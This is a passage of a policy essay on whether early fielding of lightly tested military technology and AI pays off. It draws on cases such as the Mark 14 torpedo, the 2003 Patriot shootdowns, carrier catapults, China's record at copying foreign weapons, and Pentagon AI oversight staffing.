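Arthur's users each choose for themselves, but an army can plan for all its units. If it knew the numbers in the table, it could order its first four units to use B and accept a worse system for a while. Usually, though, it will know only how A has improved, because nobody has fielded B.

### The submarine reactor on land

Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) applies the theory to a technology that began in the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, chose a light-water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water, because it was compact enough for a submarine. The submarine USS Nautilus first went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. Rickover then supervised the first large American civilian nuclear plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957 and used a design adapted from one for an aircraft carrier.

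By the 1960s, when electricity companies were ready to order many reactors, American manufacturers had far more experience with light-water reactors than with any other type. They gained still more by selling some early plants at fixed prices that lost them money. Light-water reactors came to dominate the market, although Cowan says experts considered them inferior to other designs.

The claim that the American design was inferior is open to doubt. Britain stayed with gas-cooled reactors, and one of its stations, Dungeness B, took about 18 years from order to first power. Canada built heavy-water reactors successfully, so a country could avoid the American design if it was willing to pay for its own. Rickover's reactor was also a very good submarine reactor. If the early choice did harm, it was because companies carried the design over to power stations, where small size matters much less.

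### What ties a force to its first version

The army with the drone-spotting software could get stuck with it in several ways. Engineers write the alarm system and the gun controls to accept the software's particular output, so a replacement needs new connections to both. Instructors teach thousands of soldiers its screens and how it behaves. Depots fill up with spare cameras that fit nothing else. If the contract leaves the supplier owning the technical data, no competitor can repair or improve the system. The army also writes a manual specifying where the operator stands and who may order fire, and officers plan exercises around it.

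Each of these makes the present system more useful but the next one more expensive. Contracts are probably the easiest to get wrong early, because a buyer in a hurry has little time to bargain over data. Congress's auditors have reported that the Pentagon lacks technical data it needs to do more of its own F-35 fighter maintenance.

### Whether modular designs help

The usual reply is that a modern system should be modular and open, with parts that connect through published interfaces so that any supplier can replace one without touching the rest. Since 2019, US federal law has required new major weapons programmes to take this approach where practicable. In early 2025 the GAO reported that 14 of the 20 programmes it examined had done so at least to some extent, but none had formally analysed the costs and benefits.

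American submarine sonar is good evidence that the approach can work. Since the late 1990s the navy has run its sonar software on commercial computers, and it installs new hardware and software every few years without replacing the underwater sensors.

The Littoral Combat Ship went much less well. The navy designed it to swap equipment for hunting mines, submarines or small boats within days. In 2016 the navy gave up on routine swapping and assigned each ship one job, and in 2022 it moved to cancel the anti-submarine equipment. The mine-hunting equipment was not ready for service until 2023, about 15 years after the first ship, so the ability to connect new equipment had been of little use for that job until then.

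Sonar processing suits modular design because sensor data keep roughly the same form. But an interface can itself become too difficult to change. If the army's standard carries only a drone's position, a later camera that recognizes the type of drone cannot pass that information to the guns. The addition of Claude to Maven suggests that modular design is still promising for AI.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

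A better part is also useless if the crew switches it off, as American submariners did with the magnetic trigger in their main torpedo, the Mark 14. The trigger, part of the secret Mark 6 exploder, was meant to sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead under the keel, where the hull had no armour. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the navy fired two torpedoes with the new device at an old submarine in May 1926. One passed underneath without exploding, and the other broke the submarine in two.

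The navy did not test the magnetic exploder on a real ship again before the war. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* suggests the reason was the cost of destroying ships and torpedoes. Secrecy made the problem worse because submarines carried a dummy version until the summer of 1941, and their crews did not know the real one existed.

The Mark 14 turned out to have three serious faults, and each helped to hide another.

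| Fault | Why testers and crews missed it | When the navy dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | Practice heads were lighter than real warheads, and the depth recorder had the same error as the depth control | Confirmed August 1942 |
| Magnetic exploder went off early | Torpedoes that ran too deep seldom set it off | Pacific Fleet disabled it in mid-1943 |
| Contact exploder failed on square hits | Deep running and early explosions meant fewer direct hits | Autumn 1943 |

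One warning came in 1938, when a destroyer command in California found that half its practice torpedoes had failed. Many came up from water 90 feet deep with mud on their noses. The investigator blamed poor maintenance.

In June 1942 Charles Lockwood, then the admiral in charge of submarines in south-west Australia, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net and measured the holes. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, disputed his result and confirmed the fault only after he repeated the test. The dispute about the magnetic exploder took longer to settle. Submariners thought that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau estimated no more than 2%. According to NavWeaps, many captains sailed with the device switched on, as ordered, and disabled it once out of sight of land. Admiral Chester Nimitz officially ordered it disabled in June or July 1943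 (accounts differ).

Torpedoes then hit ships and did not explode. USS Tinosa fired 15 at a large Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but no torpedo exploded after the first two salvoes. Lockwood had dummy warheads dropped 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven out of ten failed, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League. The impact bent the firing pin's guides. A lighter pin solved the problem, and the first submarine with a full load of modified torpedoes left Pearl Harbor on 30 September 1943, almost 22 months after the Japanese attack.

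The Mark 14 is a poor example of haste, because the navy did not rush it, but it does show what happens when crews discover faults that cheap tests could have found. If the navy had given the exploder to a few submarines in the 1930s and let them test it against old hulks, it would probably have found most of these faults in peacetime.

### Patriot in 2003

Crews of the Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake and trusted the machine too much. Patriot entered service in 1984 with an automatic mode in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a contractor's engineer told him the logic for this mode came from Safeguard, which was built to shoot at nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The army at first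 told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, fired, and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

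- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were too broad for the known threat from Iraq.
- The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's signal automatically, had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes that could have helped.
- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
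- The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could double-check before any fired. On 2 April interference between radars produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired at once. The missile searched for a target, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

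In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the identification system had also performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more control.

It also pointed out that Patriot crews had faced nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 friendly sorties. Even if the computer mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its recommendations to fire would be wrong.

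### Too little trust and too much

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a useful machine too little leave it switched off, and people who trust it too much rely on it where it fails. Trust also has to vary with the situation, as it did for the soldiers who watched the sky themselves only when it sleeted.

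People seem to judge machines rather harshly after seeing them make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked about 360 people to predict how well business students had done, using details from the students' applications. Participants could earn money for accuracy and had to choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. Roughly six in ten of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had seen its forecasts and errors. The model was more accurate than the participants, but even those who had seen it outperform them tended to reject it.

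In a later study, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. About three-quarters of those who could adjust the forecasts chose the model, compared with about a third of those who could not. The participants were making predictions about students and test scores, with small sums at stake, so the percentages may not apply to soldiers under attack.

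Other experiments have found that people rely too much on automated advice. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed people brief images and asked them to pick out enemies for a simulated drone strike. An AI adviser then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not trained operators, and they had no chance to learn that the advice was worthless.

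Experience with AI may help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an AI or a person. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to using it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. A short training course might therefore leave operators with the level of knowledge at which they are most likely to rely on AI too much.

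Kane and Chaudhry think language models make operators more likely to defer too much, because the models produce fluent recommendations with exact coordinates and ranked targets. They also point out that NSPM-11, Trump's order on AI in national security, doesn't make any office responsible for assurance or direct any money to it.

### A system that pilots came to trust

Engineers began flight research on automatic ground-collision avoidance in the 1980s, but the US Air Force did not field a system on F-16s until 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

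Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and earlier warning systems had annoyed them with false alarms. The developers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing crashes third. They flew many test dives with experienced pilots to find the last moment a pilot would normally pull up, and set the system to act after that. Pilots can also override it.

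By the early 2020s the air force credited the system with saving at least 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. One of the pilots was a student who had passed out in a hard turn. The air force released the cockpit video in 2016, and other pilots could see what the system had done.

At a rate of roughly 11 pilots in seven years, each year of delay would have meant one or two more deaths. Some of the 30 years of work was spent waiting for money and better computers rather than testing. The task is also unusually easy to test, because the ground does not move and no adversary is trying to deceive the system.

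### How long distrust lasts

Distrust of the Mark 14 as a whole ended quite soon. By January 1944 the torpedo was working well, and crews went on to sink many ships with it. It probably helped that the submariners had found a remedy themselves and were proud of it.

Distrust of the magnetic exploder lasted much longer. The bureau offered improved versions from the autumn of 1943, but the fleet would not give them a proper trial, and from April 1944 no crew used the magnetic feature. According to NavWeaps, magnetic exploders were still under suspicion 30 years after the war. Crews that had switched the device off could not find out whether it had improved, and they had a contact exploder that worked.

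Patriot's setback was also long, though less complete. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Incoming missiles often leave too little time for approval, so Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily for the coalition, no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

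The army added checks before firing, accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught crews to question its classifications using cases like those of 2003. But Hawley says the army did not lengthen training much and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests.

Patriot regained its reputation mostly by shooting down missiles. Even in 2003, it engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Ukraine received its first Patriots in April 2023 and within weeks used one to shoot down a Kinzhal, a Russian missile that Vladimir Putin had called invincible. Since then, governments have wanted more Patriot missiles than manufacturers can supply. But Ukrainian crews have far fewer friendly aircraft overhead than coalition crews did in Iraq, so their success is weak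 evidence that Patriot has become better at recognizing friendly aircraft.

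## China's record as a follower

How long a force keeps its lead depends on how fast its rivals follow, as well as on how well it manages its early designs. China has been following other countries in fielding new weapons since the 1950s. It fielded its first aircraft carrier 94 years after Britain, but its first carrier with electromagnetic catapults only eight years after the United States.

### Follow times by weapon

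The table shows how many years passed between the first time another country fielded a weapon and the time China did. For the two bombs it uses first tests instead, because historians can date them more exactly. Several Chinese dates are approximate, since the PLA seldom announces when a weapon enters service. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Weapon | First abroad | China | Years | Remaining gap in quality |
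|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945, United States | 1964 | 19 | Probably small |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952, United States | 1967 | 15 | Probably small |
| Fourth-generation fighter | 1974, F-14 | 1992, Su-27 bought from Russia | 18 | None at purchase |
| The same, Chinese design | 1974, F-14 | About 2004, J-10 | About 30 | Small in the newest versions |
| Engine for such a fighter | About 1975, F100 | About 2010, WS-10 | About 35 | Probably service life |
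| Stealth fighter | 2005, F-22 | 2017, J-20 | 12 | Engines, and probably stealth from the side and rear |
| Aircraft carrier | 1918, HMS Argus | 2012, Liaoning | 94 | Large in experience |
| Carrier with electromagnetic catapults | 2017, USS Gerald R. Ford | 2025, Fujian | 8 | Unknown |
| Armed drone | 2001, Predator | By 2014, Wing Loong | 13 or fewer | Small |

The long gap for carriers is a poor measure of how fast China can copy one, because for most of that time China was too poor to try or had other priorities. Liaoning began as a partly built Soviet Kuznetsov-class ship, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. A Chinese businessman bought the hull from Ukraine in 1998, and the navy had it in service 14 years later. The Pentagon now expects China to have nine carriers by 2035, according to Army Times, against 11 American ones.

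The order changes if we count from the start of China's own effort. China decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955 and tested one in October 1964. It tested a full hydrogen bomb 32 months later, whereas the United States had taken more than seven years between the same two steps. The WS-10 engine took over 20 years from the start of development to regular service, and the J-20 fighter took roughly 20 years.

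China found it easier to build a hydrogen bomb than a jet engine, partly because Mao's government put nuclear weapons and missiles first and starved the aircraft industry of resources. The engine was probably also harder because it has to run for hundreds of hours at temperatures close to what its metal can bear, while a bomb has to work only once.

### How China absorbs foreign technology

*The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research, Development* (Cheung, 2014) describes the Chinese method as four steps: introduce, digest, absorb and re-innovate. Tai Ming Cheung, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, takes these terms from Chinese planning documents.

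Introducing a technology means getting hold of it by buying it, stealing it, reading about it or attracting a foreign company that uses it. Digesting it means studying it. In 2006 China had around 400 centres, with about 50,000 staff, for collecting and passing on scientific information, most of it from public sources. In absorption, engineers work out how to make the technology in Chinese factories, often by taking a sample apart. Re-innovation means producing a changed and sometimes better Chinese version. Original design comes later, if at all. Nuclear weapons and missiles were a partial exception, because China had to develop them largely alone after the Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1960.

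Foreign direct investment may be a more important channel than espionage, which gets most of the attention. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony given to a US congressional commission (the USCC) in 2014, called it China's largest source of technology transfer. Western aircraft companies taught Chinese suppliers to work to their standards, and every type of Boeing airliner contains Chinese parts. The best estimate of the time saved by espionage concerns the Soviet Union. In 1985 the CIA judged that stolen Western technology could shorten a well-advanced Soviet weapons project by up to two years and an early-stage one by up to five. These savings are useful, but much smaller than the lags in the table.

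Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, describe a case in which the method failed badly. In 1975 a factory in Xi'an got a licence to build the Rolls-Royce Spey, a British fighter engine from the 1960s. It bought the machine tools and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training. But it agreed to assemble only ten engines, mostly from British kits, because its managers thought they could copy the engine by taking a few apart. Rolls-Royce's advisers told the managers that the factory would learn to make the engine only by making a lot of them. The managers kept the advisers out of the workshops and sent people to the advisers' hotels with questions. China did not certify its own version until 2003, and by then the design was badly out of date.

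### The Su-27, the J-11B and the WS-10

China did better with the Su-27, a Russian fighter. It bought some complete aircraft, then signed an agreement in 1995 to assemble more under licence in Shenyang. The workers struggled at first with the new manufacturing methods, but reached their maximum rate by the early 2000s. They built around 100 aircraft, which gave them the practice that the Spey project had lacked.

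While the two governments were negotiating a second batch, the Russians discovered that Shenyang was secretly copying the aircraft as the J-11B. China replied that the J-11B was a new aircraft, with better electronics, composite materials and its own weapons. This was partly true. In 2011 Cheung told Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, that the basic aircraft was still Russian but the key electronics, including the fire control, were Chinese. So China took roughly 15 years to go from buying the Su-27 to producing a version that was in some ways better.

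China took longer to develop the WS-10, an engine meant to replace the Su-27's Russian ones. At one point it reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with 400 for the Russian engine and the 25 that the German air force accepted for its jets in 1944. However, China's air force did not have to wait for the WS-10, because it could keep buying Russian engines while Chinese engineers worked on the faults. By about 2021, versions of the WS-10 powered new J-10s and J-20s. The Pentagon still expects further progress to be gradual, according to FlightGlobal.

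### Does complexity protect the leader?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, the critics of Horowitz's statistics, think cases like the WS-10 are now normal. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that the best weapons have become much harder to copy over the past century because they have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts.

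This hurts a follower in two ways. First, the follower needs laboratories, test ranges and precise machine tools to use a stolen design, and ordinary civilian factories no longer have them. Second, it lacks tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can't fully write down. Much of that knowledge belongs to whole teams, so hiring one engineer helps little. The United States has had the same trouble reproducing its own technology. It took ten years and more than $90 million to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left.

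The Gillis test the argument by comparing two followers. Imperial Germany had little more than ten years' experience of building modern warships when HMS Dreadnought appeared, and its naval chief had obstructed research on turbines. Germany still matched the ship within three to five years. The British and German fleets were about equally accurate at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where the Gillis estimate that 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit.

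China had far more help in trying to match the F-22. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from American servers, including designs for stealth fighters. It may have examined the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999, and it spent about $22 billion on aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. But its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017 with flight software problems and older, weaker engines than its designers had planned. Some of its features also probably made it easier to detect from the side and rear. Anonymous Chinese sources said the air force had rushed it into service because of tension in the South China Sea.

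The thesis explains a lot, but comparing the J-20 with the F-22 makes it look slightly stronger than it is. The Gillis write that the J-20 cost only 14% to 20% less than the F-22, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million against $143 million, imply 16% to 30%. Both aircraft took about 20 years from the start of the project to service, so China saved no time. But in that time it went from copying 1950s designs to fielding a stealth fighter, a much larger step than the United States took.

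Robert Farley, an American political scientist, adds in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that export controls and patents also hold followers back, and that the Gillis say little about the arms trade. If China is slow because other countries refuse to sell it tools, the lead will last only as long as they refuse. The Gillis mention that the Soviet Union obtained the secret of quiet American submarine propellers but had no milling machines accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba illegally sold it such machines.

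### The J-20 since 2019

The Gillis claimed only that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply, not that it never would. But China has moved faster than a reader of their article would expect. It replaced the J-20's Russian engines with Chinese ones within a few years and has been testing a more powerful engine. By most outside estimates it now has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s, although the United States also has several hundred F-35s. A second Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35, has flown from a carrier.

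In May 2025, Pakistani pilots flying Chinese J-10C fighters shot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales, according to American officials. This suggests that older-generation Chinese fighters can now compete with good Western ones, but one battle is weak evidence about the aircraft, because long-range missiles and good warning from radar may have mattered more.

China fielded the J-20 while it was still immature, putting it into service with temporary engines, training pilots on it and improving later batches. This seems to have worked reasonably well, perhaps because nobody attacked China in the meantime. Nobody outside China can say how close the newest J-20 comes to the F-22, since the two have never fought.

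### Electromagnetic catapults

Aircraft carriers allow a more direct comparison of going first and going second. A steam catapult pushes an aircraft along the deck with a piston, while an electromagnetic catapult pulls it with a row of electromagnets that switch on in sequence. The crew can set the force of an electromagnetic catapult more exactly, so the same catapult can launch a light drone or a heavy strike aircraft.

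The US Navy put new catapults on USS Gerald R. Ford before it knew how reliable they would be. In December 2013, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported that the catapults, arresting gear (the wires and engines that stop landing aircraft), weapons lifts and radar posed a serious risk because their reliability was poor or unknown. The navy accepted the ship in 2017 anyway. It required the catapults to average 4,166 launches between serious failures.

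The figures below come from the testing office's reports, as cited in Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds CVN-78 Timeline Risk, Poor/Unknown Reliability New Systems*, The Maritime Executive's *Navy's Costliest Carrier Cannot Reliably Launch Fighters* and a Navy Matters blog post, *EMALS and AAG Reliability Data* (2023).

| Period | Launches | Average launches between failures |
|---|---|---|
| First launches at sea, from 2017 | 747 | About 75 |
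| November 2019 to September 2020 | 3,975 | About 180 |
| Fiscal year 2021 | 1,758 | 460 |
| March to June 2022 | 1,841 | 614 |

The catapults' reliability clearly improved with use, by a factor of about eight, but in 2022 they still averaged only 614 launches between failures, 15% of the required 4,166. The 2022 figure is rough because it rests on only three failures, but catapults that met the requirement would have had only about a 1% chance of failing three or more times in the same number of launches. At the 160 flights a day that the navy wants the ship to sustain, 614 launches between failures means a failure about every four days, compared with every 26 days if the catapults met the requirement.

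Progress has since been slow. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*, finds that catapult reliability was much the same as in the previous two years. The crew still depends on technicians ashore, and unplanned maintenance of the launch and landing equipment helped prevent a four-day test of flight operations. The navy expects to finish operational testing in fiscal 2027, ten years after it received the ship.

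Ford has still been useful. The navy deployed it in May 2023, earlier than its test plan had scheduled, and during the 2025 deployment the crew reported that the ship could fly enough missions to meet commanders' needs. The navy could take the risk partly because it had ten older carriers with working steam catapults.

China commissioned Fujian, its third carrier, on 5 November 2025, according to Chomsky's *U.S. Department of War report outlines Chinese military growth and security risks*. Its first two carriers had bow ramps and no catapults, so its navy moved from ramps to electromagnetic catapults without using steam ones. Before Fujian entered service, China released film of its catapults launching the J-35 and a radar aircraft. The American carrier Ford has yet to carry the F-35. The second Ford-class ship has been delayed to fiscal 2027, so each navy had one carrier with electromagnetic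 catapults when Fujian was commissioned.

Nobody outside China knows how often Fujian's catapults fail. China publishes nothing like the American test reports, where anyone, including Chinese engineers, can read about Ford's faults, so comparisons like this tend to make Chinese weapons look better than they are. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, lists among the Pentagon's revelations the sinking of a new Chinese navy vessel at its pier, which Beijing had not announced. Fujian's crew will also need years to learn what American crews know about running a busy flight deck.

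### Where China went first

China has sometimes led. Around 2010 it became the first country to put an anti-ship ballistic missile into regular service. The Soviet Union had tested one in the 1970s but never deployed it widely. The Chinese missile, the DF-21D, has a range of about 1,500 km and a warhead that can steer towards a ship as it comes down.

The United States had no equivalent of the DF-21D for more than a decade, partly because a treaty with Moscow banned land-based missiles of that range until 2019. It also had less need of one, since China's navy mostly stayed near home. The missile has probably made American admirals plan to keep their carriers farther from China in a war, which would benefit China even if it never fired one. But hitting a moving ship also requires satellites, radars and a fast link to the launcher, and the United States has had 15 years to work on jamming,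 decoys and interceptors. No one has used the DF-21D in war, but the Houthis in Yemen fired simpler anti-ship ballistic missiles at shipping from late 2023. American destroyers shot down several, but one hit a merchant ship in March 2024 and killed three sailors.

The United States tested a hypersonic glider before China did, but China fielded one first. A rocket carries the glider up, after which it flies to its target at more than five times the speed of sound, low enough to avoid some radars and able to turn on the way. The US Army flew one successfully in November 2011. China first tested its own in January 2014, displayed the DF-17, the missile that carries it, at a parade in 2019, and had begun fielding it by 2020. The US Army planned to field its first gliders in 2023 but missed that date.

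China therefore does lead in gliders, but it's hard to say how much this has helped it. China already had hundreds of ordinary ballistic missiles that could hit American bases in the region, and the bases had few interceptors. Gliders make defence harder still, though perhaps mainly for the best-defended targets. China may again be first with new radar aircraft and fighters. According to Air Data News, the Pentagon thinks the KJ-3000, which first flew in 2024, will probably be the world's first radar aircraft with a digital radar.

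### Is AI easy to follow?

An AI model is much easier to copy than an engine. A copied set of parameters works exactly like the original on suitable hardware, whereas a copied turbine blade may fail because the metal cooled slightly wrong. Researchers have also published many of the basic methods. In the Gillis' terms, this is knowledge that people can write down, like the assembly line, which Ford let journalists describe in detail. American companies now publish less about their best models, but Chinese laboratories release strong models of their own that are only months behind.

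Following is also easier when the hardware is sold commercially, and China makes most of the world's civilian drones and many of the motors, cameras and batteries that other countries put into military ones. A Chinese unit that wanted to copy an American AI-guided drone could probably find nearly all the parts in China.

Advanced chips are more like the WS-10 jet engine, in that stolen drawings would help only a little. Making them takes very pure materials, long practice, and machines that only a few companies can build. The United States and its allies restrict sales of those machines to China. The chip shortage holds back China's large AI models more than the small ones that run on drones.

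The Gillis expect AI in weapons to make copying harder, because countries will have to learn by trial and error how to combine it with their other systems. They are probably right about large systems. A network that takes reports from ships, aircraft and satellites and proposes targets has the same problem of many parts interfering with one another, and much of the knowledge that makes it work is in its operators' heads. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the PLA's present capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but China cannot easily buy or take apart a network like this. It has to build its own and practise with it, and is already starting to do so by putting AI into its unmanned systems.

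Command culture may also slow the PLA's adoption of AI. Cheung describes China's defence research system as hierarchical and closed to outsiders, and Erickson notes that the leadership has removed a large number of generals and admirals. Officers who fear for their careers may hide a system's faults or refuse to act on its advice without permission. But leaders who distrust their junior officers may want software that lets headquarters see and decide more. The PLA could then adopt AI quickly for central planning but slowly for anything that gives platoon commanders more freedom.

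## What early fielding of military AI would buy against China

China may be slow to copy a system as complicated as Maven, but this helps the United States only if American forces can get such systems working first. The case for fielding lightly tested AI depends on testing being the main cause of delay. If factories, training or paperwork cause most of the delay, testing less will add risk and save little time.

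### Eight causes of delay

Steckler sorts the causes of delay in American military AI into eight barriers, using autonomous drones as his main example. He also considers which of these barriers a major war would remove. The table summarizes his view.

| Barrier | Example | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Drones that navigate by camera struggle in poor visibility | Eases, but the hardest problems remain |
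| Cultural inertia | In 2016 the army's aviation chief warned that too many drones would take away from piloted aircraft | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices split responsibility for buying one small drone | Eases quickly |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to go |
| Industry | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | The worst shortages remain |
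| Testing | The robot helicopter Fire Scout took six years from first flight to clearance | Eases, down to a minimum standard |
| Integration | Units received new drones with no guidance on how to fight with them | Remains |
| Human approval | Pilots in Afghanistan could wait up to an hour for permission to fire | Eases in part |

Integration means fitting a system into real units, with trained users, spare parts, radio frequencies and a place in the plan. Steckler thinks it may be the hardest of the eight.

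It is hard to say how much time a force could save by testing less. Engineers were still developing the navy's Fire Scout during its six years of trials, and a series of accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, a year after the aircraft was cleared. With less testing, the navy might simply have had the accidents sooner. Rushing can also delay a system. The army's THAAD missile-defence system began testing in 1995 and failed for years. Its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. The first unit did not receive the system until 2008.

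Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. If testing took up the same share of time, dropping all of it from a four-year project would save seven to ten months. That probably overstates the gain, because testers do much of their work while engineers are still building, and engineers would still have to fix the faults later.

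Replicator is better evidence. The Pentagon started this programme in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, the lightly tested drones that did badly in Ukraine, so light testing did not keep the programme on schedule. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed the Pentagon's purchasing process for the delay, and Steckler also blames a shortage of factories.

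The Pentagon can also move fast without abolishing tests. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. The company had a proven design to copy, the Iranian Shahed, which helped.

In Ukraine, the strongest case on the other side, training now takes longer than approval. Approvals take two weeks, but Ukrainian soldiers say a new drone pilot needs roughly three months to become even minimally effective.

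### Unfilled posts and a missed deadline

If testing and oversight cause some of the delay, a staff shortage may be one reason. Cuts in 2025 reduced the Pentagon's operational testing office from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing has since partly recovered, but GAO warned that if the shortage continues, the office will struggle to oversee tests of whether weapons work.

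The Responsible AI Division, which oversees the proper use of AI, is smaller still. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) describes a GAO report of 14 October, which found that the division had filled three of its ten posts as of February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished. The council that coordinates the services' work on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO they had problems in those months that more cooperation could have eased. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but officials had said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganization.

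In GAO's survey of ten AI projects, officials on four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, KJZZ reports. The military cannot learn from a system that nobody monitors, and that learning is supposed to justify fielding it early. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, though, and some were at an early stage.

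ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports GAO's warning that the missing charter and the empty posts could both delay efforts to field AI quickly. This is plausible, since a project team with nobody to ask may wait or guess wrong, but GAO has not measured the delay.

The department also missed the July deadline for the first demonstrations of its Pace-Setting Projects, the January strategy's own test of speed. By mid-August it had said nothing about the projects' status, according to Kane and Chaudhry, though it may have held the demonstrations since then. Some of the projects have made progress. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) claims on its website that one of them, Swarm Forge, took new drone capabilities from development to fielded use with trained operators in 90 days. The page does not give the number of drones or describe how well they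 worked, and a copy from 30 July does not mention the July demonstrations.

The missed deadline shows that an order to hurry was not enough to produce results on time. Testing could have contributed to the delay, but the missed deadline alone does not establish the cause.

### Who is ahead in using AI

The Foreign Affairs article *China's AI Arsenal* (Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, 2026) opens with a September 2025 parade in Beijing, where the PLA showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones. Governments choose what to display at parades, and a jet shown on a lorry may be years from service.

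Contracts are better evidence, though they do not show that a unit uses the product. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* cites a CSET study of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, or about 120 a month. State-owned companies and military research institutes dominate, but a growing number of smaller, newer suppliers win work. The contracts, together with the quick, cheap experiments that CSET found in its later review, published in February 2026, suggest that the PLA is trying many things at once.

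If military AI is mainly a contest in adoption, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute considers it, China may be ahead. The institute describes how the Chinese government steers universities and private companies towards military needs so that the armed forces can quickly adopt commercial techniques. Semafor makes a similar argument about industry, citing the drone maker DJI. China now does what the United States did in the Second World War, when car factories switched to making tanks and bombers.

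On the other reading, the United States is ahead because its forces have used AI in a large war and the PLA has not. American staff used Maven to help choose thousands of targets in Iran, and units learned things there that the PLA could not learn from exercises. The United States also has far more computing power.

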